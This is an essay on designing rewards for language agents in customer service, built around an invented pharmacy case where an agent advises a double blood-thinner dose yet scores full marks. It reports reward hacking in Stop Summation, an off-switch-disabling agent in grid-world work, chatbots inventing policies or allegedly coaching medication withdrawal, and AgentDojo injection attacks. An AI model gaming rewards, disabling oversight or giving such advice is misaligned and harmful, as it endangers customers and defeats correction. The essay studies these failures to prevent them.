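# Encoding unrecoverable harms and safety floors in the rewards of customer-facing language agents

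## How customer-facing agents are trained, and what a check of the final state misses

A customer-facing agent is a language model that talks with a company's customers and can change the company's records during the conversation, for example by booking, cancelling, refunding or rescheduling. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) describes growing use of such agents in customer support, travel and enterprise work. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a service agent, the natural thing to score is the result, such as whether the refund went out or the booking is now on the right day.

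A reward based on a check of the final state depends only on how the conversation ends. An agent can earn full reward even if it told the customer something along the way that put her in hospital, a harm no later message can undo. Researchers working on this problem want a reward that registers such harms and ranks them below every safe outcome, without making the agent refuse too many requests. Much of their evidence comes from 2025 and 2026 preprints on small models or on agents built for tasks other than customer service.

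### The agent, the company rules and the simulated customer

Agents act through tools, which are functions such as one that cancels an order. The model calls a tool by writing out its name and arguments, and ordinary software then runs the call and returns a result. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a test bed for such agents that many later papers reuse. It simulates a shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has seven tools that change records and eight that do not.

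The agent also works under a written document of company rules, supplied with the shop or the airline. The shop exchanges an order only if its status is "delivered", and the customer must confirm a return first. The tools enforce some rules, for example by returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the document. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the agent itself has to enter how many bags the customer pays for. Papers usually call this document the "policy", but below, that word is used only in its reinforcement learning sense, the agent's learned way of behaving, which training changes.

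A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one shop task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt and sad, and her replies are very brief. Yao and colleagues worded each instruction so that the company rules allow only one final state of the database, and they ran every shop task more than 40 times to catch ambiguous wordings.

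Simulated customers also make mistakes. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured a 40% error rate for the simulated shop customer, with 12% critical errors. The rates were 16% and 6% in a new phone-company domain, where the customer operates a mock phone through tools and has less room to improvise. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed τ-bench conversations in which GPT-4o played both customer and agent. They saw customers drift from their instructions, typically late in a long exchange, and agents break company rules, for instance by trying to exchange an order that no longer had the status "delivered". In training, the agent receives the reward regardless of which side made the mistake.

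### From one score to a change in behaviour

*MUA-RL* (2025) and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), for example, use reinforcement learning to train agents that hold conversations like these. A common method for turning scores into changes in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its mathematics model DeepSeekMath. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the score an attempt should get, then compares the real score with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and compares attempts with one another.

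It begins by sampling a group of $G$ conversations on the same task, with the same customer instruction and the same starting records. They differ because both language models choose their words partly at random. A program scores each one, which gives the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread:

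$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + \delta}$$

The result $A_i$ is the conversation's advantage. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero when the scores are all equal. Training then raises the probability of what the agent wrote in conversations with a positive advantage and lowers it in conversations with a negative one. To keep each step small, clipping removes the gain from moving a word's probability far from its value under the policy that produced the conversations, and a separate term penalizes distance from a fixed reference model.

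If six of eight conversations on one task end with the right records, the rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. In general, if a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the advantage is larger in magnitude for the rarer outcome.

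Each conversation gets a single advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a version for 0/1 rewards in which every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same $A_i$. The greeting, the correct tool call and any bad advice in between are therefore all reinforced or discouraged with the same weight.

Only differences in score within the group affect training. If all eight conversations score 1, all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if three of the eight customers heard something dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which the scores hardly vary. If seven of the eight conversations succeed, the one failure has an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1.73 for each failure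 when six succeed. Some researchers therefore leave the division out, but this gives less weight to tasks where almost every attempt fails and a few succeed, which may be where the model has most to learn.

### How τ-bench and τ²-bench score a conversation

GRPO works with whatever reward a developer supplies. In τ-bench the reward is a product of two yes-or-no checks, $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$. The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the expected one exactly. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. For Mei Davis, the return of the water bottle must be the only change to the records, and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" must appear in the agent's messages. The agent can otherwise word its messages freely, and no human has to grade them. Yao and colleagues call this check fast and faithful, but they note that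 a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient", since the agent might issue the return without asking for the confirmation that the rules require.

In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues increased the kinds of check to five. As before, a check can compare databases or look for required information in the messages. It can also test conditions on the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service, or require that every tool call in the reference solution occurs somewhere in the conversation. The fifth kind checks whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. This needs a judge, meaning the program or, usually, the language model that decides whether a criterion was met. Each task uses a subset of the five, and the phone-company tasks use only the conditions on the final state.

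Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) note in *A Matter of TASTE* that τ-bench supports checks on actions and communication, but most tasks exclude them from the main reward. In their own work they check only the final state, for simplicity and because published results usually do the same. Another reason to leave out checks on individual steps is that many different conversations can solve a task, so these checks could fail a good one for taking an unexpected route.

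Not all training setups check only the final state. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* counts an airline or shop task as passed only if the records are right and the agent conveyed the essential information. But the information check doesn't cover what else the agent told the customer.

### The pharmacy conversation

In an invented case, a pharmacy delivers repeat prescriptions. Under company rules, its support agent must move deliveries on request and pass every question about doses to a pharmacist. A customer writes that she will be away on Tuesday, when her parcel is due. The agent asks for the order number. She gives it, and adds that she forgot yesterday's blood-thinning tablet. At turn 4 the agent tells her to take a double dose tonight to make up for it, and asks which day would suit her. She picks Thursday, and the agent moves the delivery and confirms the change.

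The expected records show a delivery on Thursday, and so do the final ones. The reward is 1.

Adding more of τ²-bench's checks does not help much. The agent's messages contain the required information, "Thursday", the final state meets its condition, and the agent made the one record-changing call in the reference solution. Only a check written as a plain-language statement could lower the score, and only if whoever wrote the task had thought to include one about dosing advice in a task about a delivery date.

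Suppose that two of the six successes in the group of eight contain the double-dose advice, and that in the two failures the agent handled the dose question properly but entered Wednesday by mistake. The two dangerous conversations each get +0.58, for a total of about +1.15. Of the six conversations with a safe answer at turn 4, four get +0.58 and two get −1.73, for a total of about −1.15. On balance, this group teaches the agent to recommend the double dose. In another sample, the date mistakes could fall in the dangerous conversations instead, and training would then discourage the advice. Training reinforces whatever answer at turn 4 happens to accompany a correct delivery date, and nothing in the reward corrects this.

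### How often success hides a violation

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted real cases of a milder kind. They ran Gemma 4 26B, an open model of modest size, on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench. They then replayed every tool call that changed a record against clauses they had encoded by hand from the company rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. Of 250 airline conversations, 98 passed the benchmark's own scoring, but 17 of those broke at least one encoded clause. In the shop, 52 of the 239 passing conversations did.

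These numbers depend on how one reads the confirmation rule. The count assumes that each change to a record needs its own "yes" from the customer. If one "yes" may cover a whole batch of changes that the agent has announced, the violating passes fall to 9 for the airline and about 24 for the shop, calculated from the rates the paper reports. Most of the 52 shop cases were second changes on a single confirmation, which many customers would not mind. The airline clauses also wrongly flagged 10 of the 234 violating calls across all conversations, passed or not, because those calls only changed the cabin, which the airline's rules permit. With a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, the airline count was 11 of 57 on either reading.

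A companion paper, Yu's *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), reports much lower figures for the same airline domain. Yu retrained agents on their own rule-abiding conversations and found a violation in 10 of 189 successful conversations, and in 1 of 152 when a program blocked forbidden calls as the agent made them. Yu's explanation is that a forbidden change usually leaves the wrong records behind, so the conversation fails anyway, and successful conversations almost always comply with the rules. Yu also notes that the 17 of 98 figure shows this is not a fixed property of airline tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads, 71 of 570 successes contained a call that the rules forbade. In 26 of those 71, though, the checker had refused the change the user asked for.

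| Setting | Successful conversations | With a violation | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 26B | 98 | 17 (9 on the looser reading) | 17% (9%) | Yu and colleagues |
| Shop, Gemma 4 26B | 239 | 52 (about 24) | 22% (10%) | Yu and colleagues |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 11 (11) | 19% (19%) | Yu and colleagues |
| Airline, forbidden calls blocked | 152 | 1 | 0.7% | Yu |
| Airline, nothing blocked | 189 | 10 | 5% | Yu |
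| AgentDojo, under attack | 570 | 71 (45 without the wrongly refused requests) | 12% (8%) | Yu |

A final-state reward, then, works fairly well when the harm is a wrong record. An ineligible cancellation shows up in the database, and the agent loses its point. The database doesn't show a skipped confirmation or what the agent told the customer. The table's counts also cover only tool calls and leave out what agents said, so the pharmacy conversation would have been recorded as clean in all six rows.

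### Scoring the path as well as the result

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for spoken service calls, grades what the agent says as well as the final state. It tested twelve voice agents on 213 scenarios from airline service, hospital personnel administration and company IT support, five times each. Task completion, the familiar check of the final state, is scored 1 if a digital fingerprint of the final database matches that of the expected database, and 0 otherwise. For the faithfulness score, a language-model judge reads the conversation and uses a rubric, a written set of criteria with a rating scale, to rate whether the agent stayed within its instructions, the company rules, the tool results and what the customer had said. Misquoting a fee lowers this rating even when the right fee ends up on the bill. A third score, speech fidelity, covers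 whether the agent pronounced codes, dates and amounts correctly.

A conversation passes on accuracy only if task completion is 1, faithfulness is at least 0.5 and speech fidelity is at least 0.95. Bogavelli and colleagues did not use a plain average because a good score on one measure can hide a major failure on another. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 73.9% of its tasks, the highest share of the twelve systems, but only 46.7% of its conversations passed. About 37% of its conversations that ended with perfect records failed on another measure. Its speech fidelity averaged 0.996 and its faithfulness only 0.360, so most of these failures must have come from what it said or did during the conversation. A developer who compared only final records would have chosen it over a system built around GPT-5.4, which completed fewer tasks (60.9%) but passed more often (50.4%).

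These figures depend on the judge's accuracy. On faithfulness, the judge's agreement with human raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.74 between two human linguists. That is reassuring for ordinary lapses such as a misquoted fee, but the score combines all ratings, with no separate figure for rare, dangerous ones.

EVA-Bench is a test, not a training method, but a company could turn its pass rule into a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. The double-dose conversation would then very probably score 0, as would one in which the agent politely fails to find the order, and GRPO would treat the two as equally bad.

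Training can account for harm in several ways. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when a violation occurs. Yu writes one as $r = u - \lambda v$, where $u$ is 1 for a completed task, $v$ is the number of forbidden tool calls and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. A gate cancels or caps the rest of the reward when a safety criterion fails, so the pharmacy agent gets little or nothing for the correct delivery date. A constraint limits how much harm the policy may cause, say to one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations, and training adjusts the weight of a penalty to keep the policy within that limit. A safety floor is a scoring rule that places every conversation with a specified harm below every conversation without it. Under a safety floor, an agent that enters the wrong day, or gives up and fetches a colleague, still scores higher than one that gets the delivery right but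 tells the customer to double her dose.

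## What makes a harm unrecoverable

A harm is unrecoverable if neither the agent, the company nor the customer can later undo it at acceptable cost. Undoing it means returning the person harmed to their earlier position, or giving them something they could reasonably accept as equally good. If an agent cancels the wrong flight and has no tool to reinstate it, but a colleague can rebook the same seat, the harm is recoverable. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work already under way, defines irreversible actions in nearly the same way, as those for which no compensation exists or the cost of compensation is prohibitive.

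### Severe harms, broken rules and missing undo buttons

A harm's severity is separate from whether it can be undone. A shop that charges a customer $4,000 twice may do her serious harm by leaving her unable to pay her rent that week, but promptly refunding her and covering the bank's late fee will put most of it right. An agent that tells a caller what his sister bought last month may do only slight harm, yet nobody can make him forget it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls by how far someone can reverse their effects, and keeps that question apart from severity and from whether the agent had permission.

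Whether an agent broke a company rule doesn't determine whether the harm is unrecoverable. Most of the violations that Yu and colleagues found in successful shop conversations were second changes made on a single confirmation, which a shop can usually reverse. An agent can also follow every written rule and still injure a customer, for example if no rule covers doses.

Whether a harm is recoverable depends on whether what was lost can be restored, which engineers can easily confuse with whether a database write has an undo command. Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo commands. In one database, updates took effect immediately, so the rollback command did nothing, but a second update with the saved old value restored the record. In another test, the undo command worked, but restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edit in all eight trials that included such an edit. *Task-State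 Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary software, lists completed financial settlements as irreversible. That is a sensible warning to show before someone clicks "confirm", but the harm is recoverable if the customer can get the money back.

### Statements, reliance and the time left for a correction

A false statement usually does no harm until someone relies on it by acting, or failing to act, because of it. The reliance interval runs from the statement to the last moment when a correction could still prevent the harm. In the pharmacy conversation, it starts at turn 4, when the agent recommends a double dose of blood thinner, and ends when the customer takes the tablets that night. Until then, the agent can correct itself in its next message or a pharmacist can phone her, but afterwards she may need medical care.

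A correction often comes after the conversation has ended, and it has to reach the person who is relying on the false statement. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes coding software, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device, a rule that did not exist. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the invented rule had spread on Hacker News and Reddit before the company's correction reached users. Readers there might have acted on it, and Cursor had no list of them.

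An accurate message can also come too late. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete results. In one condition where the action was an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through. A reward therefore has to depend on when a correction comes as well as whether it comes. How much credit a late correction should earn is a separate question.

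### Four cases

Money could repair the harm in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but the airline accepted no applications after travel. Moffatt booked the outbound flight the same day and, five days later, a return flight for C$845.38. A correction on 14 November would have come too late for the outbound ticket, but Moffatt could still have asked for the reduced fare before booking the return. Air Canada did not admit that the chatbot had used "misleading words" until February 2023.

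The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, held the airline responsible and sought to put Moffatt in the same position as if the answer had been accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The harm was recoverable because the loss was financial and the award replaced it. Recovering the money still took fifteen months and required a screenshot of the chat and a legal claim, and many customers would have given up.

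A missed dispute deadline is harder to classify. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Regulation Z, the US rule on credit billing errors, generally requires a written notice to reach the creditor within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. Suppose an agent tells a customer that it has opened a dispute when it has not. She stops worrying, and the deadline passes unnoticed. She loses the formal procedure, but she can still recover if the card company credits the disputed amount. If an agent instead gives a tenant the wrong date for contesting an eviction and the tenant misses the deadline, the tenant may lose a home and be unable to get it back with any later payment.

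Disclosing personal data can harm customers even if they never rely on anything the agent says. The harm begins when the wrong person reads the data, so there may be no time for a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify content that an agent deliberately sends to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message. For a customer, though, whether the harm can be undone depends on the data. A bank can cancel a leaked card number and issue another, but it has no comparable remedy for a leaked diagnosis, or for a home address that an agent has given to a violent former partner.

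The fourth case is an unproven allegation about a general chatbot, not a company's service agent. On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports their claim that the chatbot encouraged her to reduce her seizure medication without medical supervision and to keep the plan from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* says the complaint describes a schedule that cut her daily 400 milligrams to zero over roughly 25 days. She took her last dose around 10 February 2026 and reportedly died on 12 February. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. It had not answered in court when IBTimes UK reported the suit. Sen (2026),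 in *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*, notes that a harmful outcome does not by itself prove negligence.

If the allegations are true, the reliance interval lasted for weeks. Mint, citing the New York Times's review of the messages, reports that Wan voiced concern about the reduction at least 158 times. Many of those were chances to send her back to a doctor. The schedule could still have been corrected for most of its length, and it became part of an unrecoverable harm because no effective correction came.

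### Measures of irreversibility from reinforcement learning

Some researchers have tried to measure irreversibility without listing harms in advance. They model an agent's surroundings as a set of states, each a complete description of the situation, and ask how an action changes what the agent can still reach or achieve.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state $c$ with a baseline $b$, for example the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in its last step. $R(x, y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, is smaller the more steps the trip takes, and is 0 if there is no way. With $N$ possible states in all, the penalty is

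$$D(c, b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(b, y) - R(c, y)\big)$$

The penalty depends on how much harder the action has made each possible state to reach, averaged over all states. States that became easier to reach count as zero. The agent's reward falls by this average times a weight $\beta$.

The average matters because if the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed this problem in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box permanently into a corner, and on a slightly longer route, it pushes the box aside. It can't restore the exact starting position on either route, so the simpler penalty was at its maximum for both. The agent therefore took the short route under that penalty, but took the longer one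 with relative reachability.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions $R_i$ and estimates $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the best total it could still earn on each one after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Doing nothing is written $\varnothing$:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

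The method compares the agent's prospects on each extra goal after acting with its prospects after doing nothing. It adds up the differences, divides by the total prospects after doing nothing, and subtracts the result times $\lambda$ from the ordinary reward. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off-switch improves its prospects on almost every goal. In five grid worlds, an agent with a perfect model of its surroundings avoided every side effect, even though Turner and colleagues drew the extra goals at random. An agent without such a model still disabled the off-switch, because the penalty did not cover an effect that came two steps later.

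Both methods need a great deal of knowledge about the environment. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from experience instead. They define an action's degree of reversibility as

$$\varphi(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\; p_\pi\big(s \text{ occurs again later} \mid \text{the agent takes } a \text{ in } s\big)$$

which is the best chance, over all ways $\pi$ of behaving afterwards, of getting back to the state before the action. To approximate it, they show a classifier pairs of moments from past episodes and train it to tell which came first. If two states always occur in the same order, a hard-to-reverse step probably lies between them.

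Habit can also make events occur in a fixed order, as Grinsztajn and colleagues warn, and service conversations are full of such habits. A greeting always precedes a goodbye, for example, but saying goodbye harms nobody. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the classifier favours short-horizon judgments because it compares moments within a fixed time window. A medication plan, however, can take weeks to cause harm.

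### What company records leave out

Suppose a developer applies these formulas to a service agent and takes the company's records as the state. In the pharmacy conversation, the message recommending a double dose changes no record. The agent can reach the same database states after sending it as after doing nothing, so the relative reachability penalty is zero. It can also achieve every goal defined over the records as well as before, so the attainable utility penalty is zero too. The records never left their earlier state, so the degree of reversibility is 1, meaning perfectly reversible. Moving the delivery to Thursday is harmless, but it would be scored as riskier than the message because it changes a record.

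*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reversibility check for service agents. It places each record-changing tool call in one of five tiers, from exact reversal down to side effects outside the system, which score 0. A sequence of calls gets the score of its least reversible step. The check reconstructs the current state at every turn from the τ²-bench database and the tool calls already made, so it doesn't account for what the agent says to the customer or what the customer does after hanging up.

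A developer could include the customer's condition in the state. The phone-company tasks in τ²-bench already include a mock phone whose condition a program can read. For the pharmacy, the developer would have to simulate whether the customer takes the tablets, what else she takes and how her body responds, and the reward would be only as accurate as that medical model. Judging the agent's statement is more practical, based on what a customer who believed it would foreseeably do and whether anyone could repair the result.

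### Why successes should not pay for unrecoverable harms

An ordinary reward adds up points across conversations, so enough small gains can offset a serious harm. Suppose each completed task earns 1 point and each dangerous answer loses 50. Over 2,000 conversations, agent B completes 60 more tasks than agent A but gives one more customer dangerous advice. B finishes 10 points ahead, so training favours it. Krakovna and colleagues allow such trades on purpose, because an agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs, and a large enough reward should outweigh the penalty for breaking them. Grinsztajn and colleagues also note that a penalty permits irreversible behaviour when the benefits outweigh it, and they offer the option of rejecting such actions outright when safety comes first.

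Trading recoverable harms against gains is often reasonable. An airline whose agent serves thousands of people well and misquotes a few fares can use some of the savings to repay the people it misled. Those who bore the loss then share in the gains, as Moffatt eventually did.

When a harm is unrecoverable, the people who benefited can't compensate the person who was harmed. The 60 customers who got correct delivery dates can't give the one who took a double dose anything that would undo the injury. Courts award money for deaths, but it goes to the survivors. Adding 60 correct delivery dates and one injury into a single total therefore treats separate people as if they were one customer whose gains outweighed the loss.

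The conclusion that such harms should never be traded for benefits also requires the premise that small benefits to many people do not justify injuring someone who never agreed to the exchange. Someone who judges actions only by total welfare will object that large enough benefits to enough people can outweigh any injury. This disagreement matters less in customer service, because the agent can nearly always deliver the benefit without the harm, for example by moving the parcel or passing the dose question to a pharmacist. A rule against the trade therefore sacrifices little benefit on either view. Ranking individual conversations does not fully enforce that rule, because training still averages the scores. Constraints on the rate of harm are the more formal solution.

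#### Isn't every act irreversible?

Strictly speaking, every harm is unrecoverable, since nobody gets back even the minute spent on a wrong answer. A measure that requires an exact return to the past therefore fails here, as it did with the box. The definition requires only that the person affected be no worse off in any way they would reasonably mind. Waghmare and Sufi's "compensable" class also allows a small difference, provided a known further action reaches an accepted equivalent state at a bounded cost. In their scheme, though, the party that accepts the difference is the one whose ability to reverse the action is being assessed, not the person affected. When they created and then deleted a database table, an empty bookkeeping table sometimes remained, which hardly anyone would care about. The drawback of allowing such differences is that people must judge which ones are acceptable,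 and they will disagree.

#### Refusing help can kill too

A customer who asks about a missed blood-thinner tablet and gets only "I can't discuss medicines" may guess wrong about what to do, so a rule shouldn't treat silence as safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) use a better baseline than doing nothing. They measure harm against a safe default policy in the same circumstances and penalize the agent only for doing worse than that default. They tested this on a simulated rover and a truck with a trailer, where the default might be to brake. A suitable default for the pharmacy agent is to act as a careful employee would, by telling the customer not to double the dose, connecting her to a pharmacist immediately, and saying when to seek urgent care. An agent that leaves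 her worse off than this default would has harmed her, whether through bad advice or a refusal.

#### Some risk is always acceptable

Any pharmacy that delivers medicines accepts some chance of a fatal mix-up. Vaskov and colleagues also point out that zero violations may be impossible in some environments, and that penalizing unavoidable violations makes the penalty weight grow without limit and destabilizes training. The argument against trading allows some risk, provided that someone sets the tolerated rate in advance, for reasons they could defend to the people exposed to it, and does not raise it because deliveries had a good week. Choosing that rate still means weighing the service's benefits against rare injuries, but people do so openly and once instead of leaving it to an optimizer.

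### A grading for reward designers

The following scale classifies harms by what anyone can repair for the customer. It adapts Waghmare and Sufi's five classes, which run from "no effect" to "irreversible" and are based on what the agent can reverse with its existing authority.

| Grade | What repair is possible | Example | Treatment in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no harm | None needed | Wrong opening hours, corrected in the next message | Ordinary scoring |
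| 1, restorable | The company can put everything back | Delivery booked for the wrong day | Loss of the task reward |
| 2, compensable | Money or a replacement leaves the customer no worse off | A false promise of a refund | Penalty in line with the cost of repair |
| 3, time-limited | Repair works only if someone notices before the reliance interval closes | A dispute the agent never filed | Larger penalty, with attention to corrections |
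| 4, unrecoverable | Nobody can restore the customer at acceptable cost | Double-dose advice that the customer follows | Safety floor if the harm is serious |

A designer should grade a statement by the worst thing a customer would plausibly do because of it, not by what the simulated customer happened to do. If a conversation contains several harms, the highest grade applies. To separate grades 3 and 4, the designer should compare the reliance interval with the time the company would need to notice the mistake. A pharmacy that reviews conversations once a week will not catch advice to take a double dose tonight in time, so that advice belongs in grade 4 unless the agent corrects it in the conversation. A wrong answer about a deadline 60 days away can stay in grade 3 if the weekly review reliably finds it.

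Severity needs its own scale, separate from recoverability. If an agent reveals a customer's first name to a stranger, nobody can undo it, but few people would consider that worse than every failed delivery. Within grade 4, the reward should also distinguish one injured customer from a hundred, for the reason Krakovna and colleagues give in their discussion of vases.

Unclear cases are the hardest to classify. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool call it does not recognize as irreversible, which makes sense when the result is a request for human approval. Strictness loses more useful work when the result is a refusal. Kang and colleagues blocked record changes that scored below 0.80 on reversibility, and average task reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. For gpt-oss-120B in the shop domain, it fell from 0.455 to 0.213. They used the scores to block calls as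 the agent ran, not to train it, and task reward does not measure the harms they prevented. Still, a designer who puts every doubtful statement in grade 4 risks a similar loss of useful work.

Graders will also disagree. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the classes in their draft list with an AI's suggestions at hand, he kept 75, raised 67 and lowered 6. Many of the differences concerned who counts as able to repair the damage and whether an outsider might have seen it. A company should write down its answers to both questions before grading starts, and have two people grade the same sample separately.

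## Scoring the whole conversation instead of its end

When a judge or a program examines every turn of a conversation, it produces a list of findings, which the developer must combine into a single number for training. Suppose the customer in the pharmacy conversation also updates her address, asks about opening hours and settles a bill, so that the agent speaks twenty times. Nineteen of its turns are faultless, but in the other it tells her to double her dose of blood thinner. How much that turn affects the score depends on how the developer combines the twenty findings.

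### Sums, averages, worst turns and flags

Let $s_t$ be the score of the agent's turn $t$, from 0 for dangerous to 1 for faultless, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the turn contains a violation and 0 otherwise. A developer can score a conversation of $T$ turns by the number of violations $\sum_t c_t$, the average score $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$, the lowest score $\min_t s_t$, or a violation flag that turns on at the first violation and stays on. In these invented examples, the flag covers only dangerous advice.

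| Conversation | Violations | Average | Worst turn | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-dose advice, 3 agent turns | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | on |
| Double-dose advice, 20 agent turns | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | on |
| Rambling in 4 of 20 turns (0.5 each) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | off |
| Two unconfirmed changes in 20 turns (0.7 each) | 2 | 0.97 | 0.7 | off |

The average ranks the long dangerous conversation above the one in which the agent merely rambled. It also rewards padding, because adding seventeen harmless turns to a conversation with the same bad advice raises its score from 0.67 to 0.95. Counting violations avoids this but ranks two skipped confirmations as worse than a double dose, unless the developer weights violations by severity. Scoring by the worst turn puts both dangerous conversations at the bottom, but gives one dangerous turn the same score as five. The flag also treats one and five the same,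 but bad style doesn't trigger it.

In real evaluations, averaging over turns dilutes the effect of individual turns. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a program revised only the simulated users' messages that a checker had flagged, and the average score over 322 dialogues rose by just 0.009. The paper does not treat that rise as evidence that the revision works, because the unrevised turns swamp any effect. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs many dialogue benchmarks in a common format, found that some benchmarks take the mean over turns and others take the minimum, so their scores partly reflect that choice. The toolkit uses the minimum by default. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) passes or fails dialogues on turn averages, but it also estimates how many get through ten turns without a failure, which is close to counting the dialogues in which no flag is raised.

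Averages can still describe a chatbot's general conduct. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored each exchange in mental-health conversations separately, and the averages closely tracked scores for whole conversations. But a judge that sees one exchange at a time misses earlier context. If the customer asks "Same again tomorrow, then?" and the agent answers "Yes", the judge needs turn 4 to recognize that this means another double dose.

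Turn-level findings can also be unreliable. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests crisis support, withdrew an analysis of how replies worsen over a conversation because clinicians' agreement on individual turns was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03. Their agreement on the final turn of the same conversations was 0.64. Raters should agree more easily on a narrow question, such as whether the agent gave a dosing instruction, than on the general quality of a turn.

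How developers combine scores also matters in training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics, using a second model to score each step of a solution. When they credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, the models learned to write high-scoring "thinking" passages without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. When they used the lowest of those scores instead, the models matched the performance of models trained on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, attributes the difference to the fact that a sum lets a few high-scoring steps offset incorrect ones.

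A weighted average helps only partly. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) gives more weight to turns where the model's safety scores vary between attempts and are low on average, so the dose question counts for more than the greeting. But as the agent improves and gives the dangerous answer only once in a hundred attempts, the formula reduces the weight of that turn.

### Why the flag belongs in the recorded state

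If two conversations both end with a delivery on Thursday, a reward calculated only from the final records cannot separate the one with the double-dose advice from the one in which the agent referred the question to a pharmacist. To score them differently, the training program has to carry a trace of the past forward. It can start a flag at $f_0 = 0$ and update it after every turn:

$$f_t = \max(f_{t-1},\, c_t)$$

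The reward then depends on the final records and $f_T$ together. In reinforcement learning terms, the flag becomes part of the state.

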